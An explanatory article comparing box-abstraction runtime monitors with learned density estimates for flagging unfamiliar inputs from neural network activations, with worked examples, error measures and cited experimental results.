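# Box abstractions and learned density estimates for monitoring neuron activations

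## What a monitor of neuron activations does

A runtime monitor for a neural network is a program that runs beside the trained network and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. The monitors described here check the activations of the network's neurons, which are the numbers it computes internally. Engineers want them mainly for perception systems, such as the camera software of a driverless car or train. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that nobody can supply the right answers while such a system is running, so any check on the network's answers has to be indirect. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, build such checks by enclosing the training activations in boxes, while machine learning researchers mostly fit probability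 distributions to them.

### Layers, neurons and a forced choice

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, and a neuron is the part of the layer that produces one entry. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant to get its pre-activation, and passes the pre-activation through an activation function. A very common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −2 and no constant, inputs of 3 and 1 give a pre-activation of −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0. Inputs of 3 and 0.25 give a pre-activation of 1, so it outputs 1.

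An activation vector contains the outputs of all the neurons in one layer for one input. For example, a layer of 40 neurons maps each image to a point in a 40-dimensional space. A monitor watches one layer, called the monitored layer, and treats part of that space, the accepted region, as normal. It raises an alarm when a vector falls outside this region.

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest output. A digit classifier given a picture of a boot therefore still answers with one of the ten digits. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that a classifier, by definition, must output one of the classes it was trained on, which do not include "do not know", and presents a monitor that adds this answer.

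### Why the network's confidence is a poor warning

Most classifiers do give a number that looks like a measure of doubt. The softmax function turns the final scores z₁ to zₖ into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

People commonly read the largest softmax output as the network's confidence, but the exponential exaggerates gaps between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a largest output of 0.67, while scores of 10, 5 and 0 give 0.993. The formula only compares the classes' scores with each other, so the largest output can be high even when the input doesn't resemble the winning class.

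In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained digit classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then ran 10,000 images of clothing through one of them. The classifier labeled about 4,000 of these images as digits with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had already reported the same problem in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%.

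*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 1. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. Because the number of regions is finite, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to the factor, so the top softmax value tends to 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but high confidence far from the training data also occurs in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a digit classifier was 99.9% confident, then forced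 the pixels back into their legal range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images.

The figure of 4,000 is not universal, though. On the same kind of clothing images, the digit classifier that Hein and colleagues trained had an average confidence of only 0.654, and its confidence was lower for a random clothing image than for a random digit about 97% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel had similarly concluded from their noise inputs that confidence is misleading when read as a probability but is often lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

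The ranking also fails on harder images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. With the cut-off set so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average. The paper attributes this to softmax confidence reflecting doubt about *which* known class fits. A familiar photograph with two known objects in it may rightly get low confidence, and a strange object may get high confidence because it happens to have the features that separate one known class from the rest.

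### The assumption about layers near the output

If the final answer is a poor guide, the vectors just before it may be a better one. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume that layers close to the output carry high-level information, and that their values are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Methods that measure distances or fit distributions rely on much the same idea. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) state it as the hypothesis that familiar inputs concentrate in a "typical" region while unfamiliar ones tend to fall farther away.

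Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the training errors had vanished. The last-layer vectors of each class drew together around their class mean until there was almost no spread within a class, an effect they named neural collapse. The evidence is much weaker that this clustering is tightest at the penultimate layer, which many monitors use. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports this for a ResNet18, a common image network.

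But these are training vectors, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not carry over fully to test images. A monitor draws its region around training vectors and then checks whether new ones fall inside it. If the vectors for new images of a known class are more spread out than the training vectors, some will fall outside the region and cause false alarms.

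Training gives no such support to the second claim, that unfamiliar inputs land somewhere else, because it only rewards a network for separating the known classes from each other. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' vectors overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard distance-based detector did barely better than chance. Forcing the known classes into tighter clusters does not help by itself either. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a training penalty that did this made the detection of unfamiliar inputs worse.

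Monitoring a layer near the output is also a rule of thumb. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of seven kinds of vision model and found that the final layer was the most reliable single choice, although combinations of layers sometimes did better. The study scored each layer by the confidence it led to, so the result is only indirect evidence about monitors that check the vectors themselves. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that the best layer varies with the kind of unfamiliar input, and that early layers are good candidates when the objects are known but the images look different.

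### The on/off pattern monitor

Box monitors had a cruder forerunner in formal methods. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed recording only which neurons fire. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each image the network classifies correctly, they record a 1 for every neuron in the monitored layer with a value above zero and a 0 for every other neuron. They keep a separate collection of these patterns for each class. In use, the monitor looks up each new input's pattern in the collection for the class the network predicted.

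A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so the 2018 design stores patterns compactly in a binary decision diagram. This is a kind of flow chart with one yes-or-no question per neuron, and it merges branches that continue in the same way. A lookup takes at most one step per monitored neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds.

Exact matching would be too strict, since a new image of a familiar digit may well differ from every stored pattern in a neuron or two. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of positions in which two patterns differ) of a stored one. If the only stored pattern is 001, a distance of 1 also lets in 101, 011 and 000. With the diagram, this enlargement takes little computation. The program lets one position at a time take either value, giving −01, 0−1 and 00−, and then takes the union.

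Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images. The first three columns below are their results, and the last is calculated from the others and the error rate.

| Hamming distance allowed | Images that set off the alarm | Share of alarms where the digit was misread | Share of all misread digits caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
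| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

As the accepted region grows, alarms become rarer and more likely to mark real mistakes, but the monitor misses more of the mistakes. On German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop-sign class and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. Raising the distance from 0 to 3 cut the alarms from 32.92% of images to 4.58%, and the share of alarms that marked real mistakes rose from about 10% to 55%. Both tests counted wrong predictions on ordinary data, not detections of unfamiliar inputs.

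The method's inventors put the practical limit for such diagrams at around 200 neurons and suggested monitoring only the neurons that most influence the output. But Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory on a computer with 8 gigabytes when they tried to monitor all 84 neurons in a layer.

A deeper weakness is that the pattern doesn't record how strongly each neuron fires. The vectors (0.1, 0, 6) and (9, 0, 0.2) both become 101. If an image of a boot drove a neuron to 50 when no digit had taken it past 5, the neuron's bit would still be 1. A later extension, which Cheng and colleagues describe in their tutorial, uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of value, but the Hamming distance is then no longer the number of neurons that differ. The alternative is to use the activation values themselves instead of bits.

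### Counting the errors

A monitor can fail by rejecting an input it should accept (a false alarm) or by accepting one it should reject (a miss). An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the monitor rejects, and the detection rate is the share of inputs it should reject that it actually rejects.

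Many monitors compute an anomaly score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a monitor for a digit classifier gives four digits the scores 1, 2, 4 and 6, two handwritten letters 3 and 5, and two photographs 7 and 9. With a threshold of 4.5, the monitor raises a false alarm on one of the four digits and detects three of the four non-digits, a detection rate of 75%. With a threshold of 6.5, it raises no false alarms but also misses the letter that scored 5, so the detection rate falls to 50%.

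Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the example, the stranger scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs of a stranger and a digit, so the AUROC is 81%. A monitor that can only accept or reject, like the first box monitors, has a single false alarm rate and a single detection rate instead of a curve.

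The 81% average combines an AUROC of 100% for the photographs with one of 62.5% for the letters. Benchmarks therefore separate far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble the training classes, from near-OOD inputs, which resemble them closely. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort test sets by content when the training set is CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Pictures of other objects count as near-OOD, while digits, textures and scenery count as far-OOD. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they found no such clear division and sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Higher scores on ImageNet's far-OOD sets are therefore partly a result of how the sets were labelled.

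The meaning of another measure, FPR95, depends on which group an author counts as positive. Li and colleagues count the familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when the threshold lets 95% of familiar ones through. Zhang and colleagues count the unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

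### Where to draw the line

None of these measures determines how a monitor should use the numbers that the on/off patterns discard. For example, a neuron might take values between 2 and 3 for 999 training images of a class and the value 9 for one more. If a new image gives 8, a box that runs from the smallest training value to the largest contains it, but a bell curve fitted to the thousand values makes it extremely improbable. A monitor could enclose every training value and reject only what lies outside, or it could model how often each value occurs and reject rare values, even ones that occurred in training.

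## The case for boxes: enclose every value seen in training

A designer who builds boxes would keep the neuron's single training value of 9 in the example. It came from a real training image that the network classified correctly, and nothing in the data suggests it is a mistake. A monitor that rejected it would raise an alarm on an input that the network handles well. Henzinger and colleagues built their monitor to enclose every such value, and most later box monitors follow their design.

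The technique comes from program analysis. A tool that checks a program usually cannot list every value that a variable may take, so it works with a range that is certain to include them all but may also include values that never occur. Computer scientists call such a simple, slightly too large set an abstraction. Similarly, a box replaces a finite set of activation vectors from training with a region that contains all of them and infinitely many others.

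If vectors near the output are similar within a class, a new image of a known class should produce a vector close to those from earlier images of that class. When it doesn't, the network has computed its answer in an unusual way, and giving a warning is safer than relying on the answer. A vector outside every box differs from all the training vectors, but an unfamiliar input may still produce a vector inside a box. For such cases, Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another kind of detector alongside.

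### Building the boxes

As with on/off patterns, a program runs the training images through the trained network again, leaves out those the network misclassifies, and keeps a separate collection for each class, but it records the activation vectors themselves. Henzinger and colleagues did not think leaving out misclassified images was crucial, but it reduced the number of misses in their experiments.

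The program then splits the vectors of each class into clusters with k-means. This standard algorithm places k centers, assigns every vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Since k-means needs to know k in advance, the program tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each k it computes Sₖ, the sum of the squared distances between the vectors and the means of their clusters. It stops at k clusters when the relative gain from one more cluster falls below a chosen threshold τ (tau):

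1 − Sₖ₊₁ / Sₖ < τ

A small τ therefore leads to many small clusters and a large τ to a few big ones.

Finally, the program draws one box around each cluster C. For neuron i, the box has the limits

lᵢ = the smallest value of vᵢ among the vectors v in C
uᵢ = the largest value of vᵢ among the vectors v in C

and it contains every vector whose entries all satisfy lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ. The accepted region for a class is the union of its boxes.

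*Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show the benefit of giving each cluster its own box. The training vectors of a two-neuron layer form two separate groups. The boxes [0, 1] × [2, 3] and [2, 3] × [0, 1] contain them all and have a total area of 2. A single box around both groups would be [0, 3] × [0, 3], with an area of 9, and it would accept the vector (1.5, 1.5), which is far from all the training vectors.

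Clustering also changes which values the monitor accepts for the neuron with the stray 9. Suppose the other 999 values are spread evenly between 2 and 3. With any τ below 0.5, the program increases the number of clusters to at least three, and k-means then puts the 9 in its own cluster. The box for that cluster contains only the point 9, so the monitor accepts a 9 but rejects an 8.

### A worked example

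Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, two monitored neurons and two classes. The monitored neurons compute

v₁ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)
v₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂)

Four training inputs belong to the first class:

| Training input | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.30, 0.45) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | (0.38, 0.51) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.48) |
| (0.2, 0.7) | (0.52, 0.48) |

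With a single cluster, the first neuron ranges from 0.30 to 0.52 and the second from 0.45 to 0.51, so the box is [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The five training inputs of the second class give the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39].

In use, the monitor compares the new vector only with the boxes of the class that the network predicts. It accepts the input if any of those boxes contains the vector and raises an alarm otherwise. In the slides for their paper, Henzinger and colleagues try two new inputs. The input (0.3, 0.7) produces the vector (0.50, 0.51), and the network predicts the first class. The first value is well within its range and the second is exactly on its upper limit, so the monitor accepts the input. The input (0.2, 0.3) produces (0.20, 0.24). The network again predicts the first class, but both values are below their ranges, so the monitor raises an alarm.

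A monitor of on/off patterns would have accepted both new inputs. Both neurons are above zero for all four training inputs and both new ones, so all six vectors have the pattern 11.

The monitor checks only the boxes of the predicted class, so it also catches some unfamiliar inputs whose vectors fall inside another class's box. For example, if a strange image produces a vector that lies only in a box for the digit 3 but the network predicts 7, the monitor rejects the image.

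Real layers have many more neurons, and one value out of range is enough to trigger an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues plotted just two of the 40 neurons in the last hidden layer of a classifier trained on two digits. Even on those two neurons, most images of a digit not seen in training lay outside every box. Checking all 40 neurons also makes false alarms more likely, because an image of a familiar digit has to stay within the limits of every one.

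### Enlarging the boxes

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false alarm. If a familiar input falls far outside the boxes, the training data were probably too sparse. If it falls just outside, the box is too tight and should be enlarged.

To find how much the box must grow to include a vector, they draw a line from the center of the box to the vector. If the line leaves the box at a distance d from the center and the vector lies at a distance of (1 + γ)d, the box has to grow by the fraction γ (gamma) in every direction. The box in the worked example has its center at (0.41, 0.48), and a new vector (0.45, 0.512) lies 0.002 outside it. Enlarging the box by 10% gives [0.289, 0.531] × [0.447, 0.513], which contains the vector. To include the rejected vector (0.20, 0.24), the box would have to become eight times as wide.

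Once the program has computed γ for every vector outside the boxes, the user can see how many alarms would remain at any enlargement and choose one with an acceptable false alarm rate. For a digit classifier with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. That value worked for the images in the experiment, but new images could need a larger one.

Widening an interval by a percentage has no effect if its width is zero. If a neuron stays at 0 for every training image in a cluster, its interval is [0, 0], and any positive value causes an alarm however large γ is. A simple fix is to move every limit outwards by a small constant, as Cheng and colleagues do in their tutorial.

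Other designers start from the false alarm rate they want. Wu, He and colleagues (*BAM*, 2024) measure the distance from each familiar vector outside the boxes to the nearest box, summing the gaps over all neurons. They then enlarge the boxes to include these vectors, nearest first, until the monitor accepts 95% of the familiar vectors.

The amount of enlargement strongly affects which inputs the monitor rejects. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on medical exam questions and used boxes to filter out questions on other subjects. They widened each interval by Δ times the neuron's standard deviation within the cluster. At Δ = 0.2, the monitor caught 84% of a set of anatomy questions but also rejected 64% of reworded medical questions. At Δ = 1, it rejected only 9% of the reworded questions but caught just 22% of the anatomy questions. Changing the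 network, by adding a fine-tuning penalty that kept each question's vector close to that of its paraphrase, helped more than changing the boxes. With this penalty, a suitably enlarged monitor caught 55% of the anatomy questions and rejected 3% of the reworded ones.

### Several layers, and the cost

To monitor several layers, Henzinger and colleagues build separate boxes for each layer and accept an input only if its activations fall inside a box at every monitored layer. Joining the layers' vectors into one long vector would have captured how neurons in different layers vary together, but they expected these links to matter little because each layer builds on the one before. Clustering also works poorly on very long vectors.

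Under their rule, monitoring another layer can only add alarms. When they tested all seven combinations of the digit classifier's last three hidden layers, most of the added alarms were correct. The last layer alone worked well enough when the network was trained on many digits, but when it was trained on only a few, no single layer did as well as the combination.

Boxes require little computation. A box for d neurons consists of 2d numbers, and checking a vector against it takes at most 2d comparisons. Building a box from m vectors takes time proportional to d × m, because the program only has to compare each value with the lowest and highest so far. Henzinger and colleagues monitored 283 neurons across four layers in their main MNIST experiment, so one box per layer takes 566 numbers in total. This total grows in proportion to the number of clusters per layer, regardless of how many training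 images are used.

### The experiments

Henzinger and colleagues used four image datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles, and German traffic signs in 43 classes. They trained each network on the first k classes of a dataset, starting with k = 2, and then tested the monitor on images from all the classes in that dataset. For example, if a network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, the digits 5 to 9 served as the novel inputs. In further tests, the order of the classes made no significant difference.

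They compared the boxes with on/off patterns and with a softmax threshold, which rejects an input if the network's confidence is below α (0.9 or 0.99). The threshold method is itself a box monitor on the output layer, with the interval [α, 1] for the predicted class and no limits for the others.

The thresholds did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. When a network was trained on three kinds of clothing, most of its softmax outputs were close to 0 or 1, even for images of a fourth kind, so only a very high threshold could reject those images. Henzinger and colleagues judged the boxes effective at detecting novel inputs on all four sets, although they reported the detection results in bar charts, not tables of rates. They also tried using the threshold to recheck inputs the boxes accepted, but found no combination that was clearly better.

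In their charts, every wrong prediction counts as an input that the monitor should reject, whether the image is familiar or belongs to an unknown class. This matters most on CIFAR-10, where some of the networks classified only 71% of familiar test images correctly.

The experiments also included a monitor whose boxes enclosed the test images of the known classes as well as the training images, to imitate a monitor with enough data. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, since every test image of a known class was already inside a box. The monitor with larger boxes still often detected almost as many novel inputs as before, so on these datasets the boxes could grow somewhat without enclosing many more novel inputs.

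The traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to cover the normal range of values well. Henzinger and colleagues therefore raised τ from 0.07 to 0.3, which gave fewer and larger clusters, and enlarged the finished boxes by 10%.

They report that the box monitor for MNIST, which covered four layers, took 8 seconds to build, plus 159 seconds for clustering, and 2 seconds to check 10,000 test images. The on/off pattern monitor, which covered one layer, took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images. The box monitor was therefore slower to build but about eight times faster to run. Running time usually matters more, since the user builds the monitor once and runs it on every input. The times below were all measured on an ordinary laptop and are averages over the different numbers of known classes.

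| Images | Neurons monitored | Clustering | Drawing the boxes | Checking all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 283 in four layers | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 602 in five layers | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 826 in four layers | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs | 84 in one layer | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s |

The check took less than a millisecond per image in every case, but the networks were small. The larger of the two designs had 77,884 hidden neurons, and Henzinger and colleagues expected clustering to become a bottleneck on bigger networks.

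### Octagons and balls

A box limits each neuron separately, so it does not capture how neurons vary together. Program analysts use a tighter shape, the octagon, which also limits the sum and difference of every pair of values. In the worked example, v₁ − v₂ ranges from −0.15 to 0.04 over the four training vectors. At the corner (0.52, 0.45) of the box the difference is 0.07, so an octagon would reject this vector although each value is within its own range. The extra precision requires many more limits, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. For 40 neurons, a box needs 80 limits and an octagon needs 3,200.

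A ball is simpler than a box because it needs only a center and one radius for all neurons. But neurons differ in how widely their values range, so a ball large enough for the most variable neuron is much too loose for the others. Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be useful.

On MNIST, boxes in four layers caught more novel inputs than octagons in the last hidden layer and raised fewer false alarms. They also took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons. This is a good practical reason to keep boxes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, since the boxes covered three more layers. The result favors using computing time to monitor more layers rather than to build a tighter shape.

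The slides by Henzinger and colleagues add a geometric reason. Octagons are convex, so they contain the line segment between any two of their points. If the vectors of a class form two separate groups, even the tightest octagon around both includes part of the empty space between them. Two boxes, one around each group, can leave that space out and require much less computation.

### Measuring the empty space

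All this depends on a good choice of τ, which Henzinger and colleagues set by hand and kept the same for all classes and layers of a network. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) introduced a way to measure the effect of τ. It draws one large box around all m vectors of a set and divides each side into m equal parts, which sets the box's resolution. This gives mⁿ cells, where n is the number of neurons whose values vary. The clustering coverage is the share of these cells that the small boxes around the clusters touch. Low coverage means that clustering has removed a lot of empty space.

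Their example has five vectors: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The large box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0], with 5 × 5 = 25 cells. Going from one cluster to two reduces the sum of squares from 1.07 to 0.22, a gain of 80%. A third cluster would reduce it to 0.11, a gain of 50%, which is below the threshold τ = 0.6, so the program stops at two clusters. The first three vectors get the box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0], which touches 4 cells, and the other two get [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3], which touches 3. The coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. The small boxes fill only 12.5% of the large one by area, but the coverage is higher because a cell counts in full even if a box only touches it.

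A real layer has too many cells to count one by one, so Wu and colleagues bound the coverage from above and below. The upper bound is the sum of the individual boxes' coverage, and the lower bound is that sum minus the overlap of each pair. For the output layer of a digit classifier, the two bounds differed by less than 0.1%. Changing τ barely affected the coverage when τ was close to 0 or 1, so they recommend finding the range in between and tuning τ there.

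They also used the training images that the network gets wrong. For each class, their monitor has one set of boxes for images that the network correctly assigned to the class and another for images that it wrongly assigned to the class. The monitor accepts a new vector that lies only in a "correct" box, returns "uncertainty" if the vector lies in boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise.

In another small example, the correct assignments to a class form two clusters, with the boxes [0.078, 0.222] × [0.062, 0.162] and [0.69, 0.79] × [0.61, 0.71]. The wrong assignments lie between them, in [0.289, 0.389] × [0.281, 0.381]. The monitor accepts the vector (0.14, 0.13) and rejects (0.58, 0.56), which is in none of the boxes. Without clustering, a single "correct" box would stretch from (0.078, 0.062) to (0.79, 0.71). It would contain the entire "incorrect" box, and the monitor would accept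 (0.58, 0.56). Frequent verdicts of "uncertainty" can thus mean that the boxes are too loose. They can also mean that the network itself does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which no choice of boxes can fix.

Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 images of clothing. At the output layer, false alarms were very rare, but the monitors missed a great many of the inputs they should have rejected, so most of the boxes were too loose. Reducing τ helped, and false alarms generally did not increase until τ fell below about 0.1. The best value varied by digit, and for four digits τ had no effect on performance. Choosing τ separately for each class always allowed a better balance of misses and false alarms than using one value for all classes.

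A small τ also removed most verdicts of "uncertainty", but that can happen without making the monitor more useful. If every cluster shrinks to one vector, the boxes become single points, and the monitor never returns "uncertainty" because it accepts almost nothing new. The experiments also did not produce a rule for choosing the layer. The output layer was best for digits, but the fourth layer from the end was usually best for a network trained on clothing.

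### Why engineers choose boxes

The method is still in use. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) attached a box monitor to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They describe such monitors as fast and based on a rather simple algorithm.

Boxes also require no assumption about how a neuron's values are distributed. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues contrast them with the common practice of rejecting any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Both methods give each neuron a lower and an upper limit, but three standard deviations cover 99.7% of the values only if the values follow a bell curve, whereas the minimum and maximum cover all the training values whatever their distribution. The user of a box monitor still has to choose the layers, τ and the enlargement,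 and the experiments show how much the results depend on these choices.

Box monitors may appeal to people who have to certify a system mainly because they never reject an input used to build them. Every alarm therefore marks a vector outside the recorded ranges. Cheng and colleagues made this argument for on/off patterns in 2018. They considered a guarantee of this kind easier to certify than a probability, because road conditions are likely to differ from those in the test set. Box monitors also arose independently in formal verification, where a proof about a network's later layers may hold only while the activations stay inside a box.

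Finally, an engineer can trace each alarm to particular neurons. For the rejected vector (0.20, 0.24), the first neuron was 0.10 below its lowest training value and the second was 0.21 below. Yahiaoui and colleagues, who count such broken limits to grade how unusual an input is, list interpretability among the advantages of boxes. But unless someone knows what the neurons respond to, the engineer can't tell what in the image caused the alarm. Dario and colleagues, who use a box monitor themselves, call rules about neuron values opaque and uninformative for system safety.

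## The case for learned densities: model how common each value is

For the earlier neuron with 999 training values between 2 and 3 and a stray 9, a single box keeps only the lowest value and the 9. A density monitor also uses how often values occur. It fits a probability density p(v) to the training vectors, which is high where they are crowded and low where they are sparse, and raises an alarm for a new vector v if p(v) is below a threshold τ.

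Checking a neural network this way dates from the early 1990s. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, argued that industry was slow to adopt neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and that inputs unlike the training data were an important source of errors. Bishop used the density of the training inputs to measure how novel a new input was, and related this novelty to the reliability of a network that monitored the flow in oil pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a density to normal medical recordings and used it to detect epileptic seizures. Later monitors apply the same idea to activation vectors.

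### The smallest region that holds 95%

Suppose a designer is willing to reject 5% of normal inputs. Many different regions contain the other 95%. If a neuron's values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the intervals from −1.96 to 1.96 and from −1.75 to 2.33 each contain 95% of them. The first is 3.92 long and the second is 4.08. The second is longer because it includes rare values on the right while leaving out more common ones on the left. The density at 2.33 is less than a third of the density at −1.75.

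The same holds in any number of dimensions. Of all regions that contain a given share of normal inputs, the one cut off at a constant density has the smallest volume. To prove this, let C be the set of vectors with density above τ, with τ chosen so that C has probability 0.95, and let A be any other region with probability at least 0.95. The two regions may overlap, and the overlap contributes equally to both. So the part that belongs only to C has at most as much probability as the part that belongs only to A. The density is above τ throughout the first part and at most τ throughout the second. Therefore

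τ · vol(only C) ≤ P(only C) ≤ P(only A) ≤ τ · vol(only A)

Dividing by τ and adding the volume of the overlap to both sides gives vol(C) ≤ vol(A).

Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, describe this as well known and add that other regions can tie with C if the density is exactly τ over a stretch of the space. In the extreme case, a neuron's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every set of total length 0.95 inside that interval is then equally good, so knowing how common each value is gives no advantage over knowing the limits.

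A small accepted region is desirable only because it leaves less room for unfamiliar inputs. If their vectors are spread evenly over the space, the share the monitor accepts is proportional to the region's volume, and the constant-density region accepts the fewest. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that several standard methods make this assumption without stating it. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, express it more loosely as the view that anomalies are not concentrated anywhere. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) assumes only that the density of unfamiliar vectors nowhere exceeds some constant B. A region of volume V then accepts at most a share B × V of them, so the smallest region has the lowest upper bound on misses.

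The assumption may well be wrong. The experiments in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggest that the intuition behind it does not carry over to deep image detectors when the anomalies are natural images. If a designer knew the density q(v) of the unfamiliar vectors, the proof would still work with probability under q in place of volume. The best region would then contain the vectors with a high ratio p(v)/q(v), which may be quite different from those with a high p(v) alone.

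In practice p is unknown too, and estimating it requires a lot of data. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) objects that the designer estimates the entire density when the monitor needs only one region. Ruff and colleagues agree that this approach generally needs the most samples, because a full density determines the regions for 90%, 95%, 99% and every other share at once. Setting the threshold is easy once the density is estimated, though. The program computes p(v) for familiar inputs, preferably ones not used for the fit, and sets τ so that 5% of these densities fall below it.

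The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate p, or a score that ranks vectors similarly. The simpler methods need less data but can represent fewer shapes of distribution.

### One bell curve per neuron

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, proposed a monitor that is almost as simple as a box and, in their own tests, mostly did as well or better. For each class c and each monitored neuron i, a program computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the neuron's values over the training images of that class. The neuron's typical range is

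[μ − kσ, μ + kσ]

with k = 2, which covers about 95% of the values if they follow a bell curve. For a new input, the monitor looks up the ranges of the predicted class and counts the neurons whose values are typical. Hashemi and colleagues call these votes. If the number of votes falls below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The four training vectors in the earlier worked example had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.079 on the first neuron, and 0.48 and 0.021 on the second, which gives the ranges [0.24, 0.56] and [0.44, 0.52]. The new vector (0.50, 0.51) gets two votes and (0.20, 0.24) gets none, so the verdicts match the box's. Both ranges are wider than the sides of the box, but only because there are so few training vectors. In a thousand draws from a bell curve, the lowest and highest values typically lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a box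 would be over six standard deviations wide, while the per-neuron monitor's range would still be four.

These narrower ranges would cause constant false alarms if the monitor required every neuron to be typical. If each neuron in a layer of 84 independently has a 95% chance of a typical value on a normal input, the chance that all 84 are typical is 0.95⁸⁴, or about 1.3%, so the monitor would reject nearly 99% of normal inputs. On average, 79.8 neurons are typical, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A monitor that required at least 76 typical neurons would accept 97.5% of normal inputs, and one that required at least 77 would accept 94.1%.

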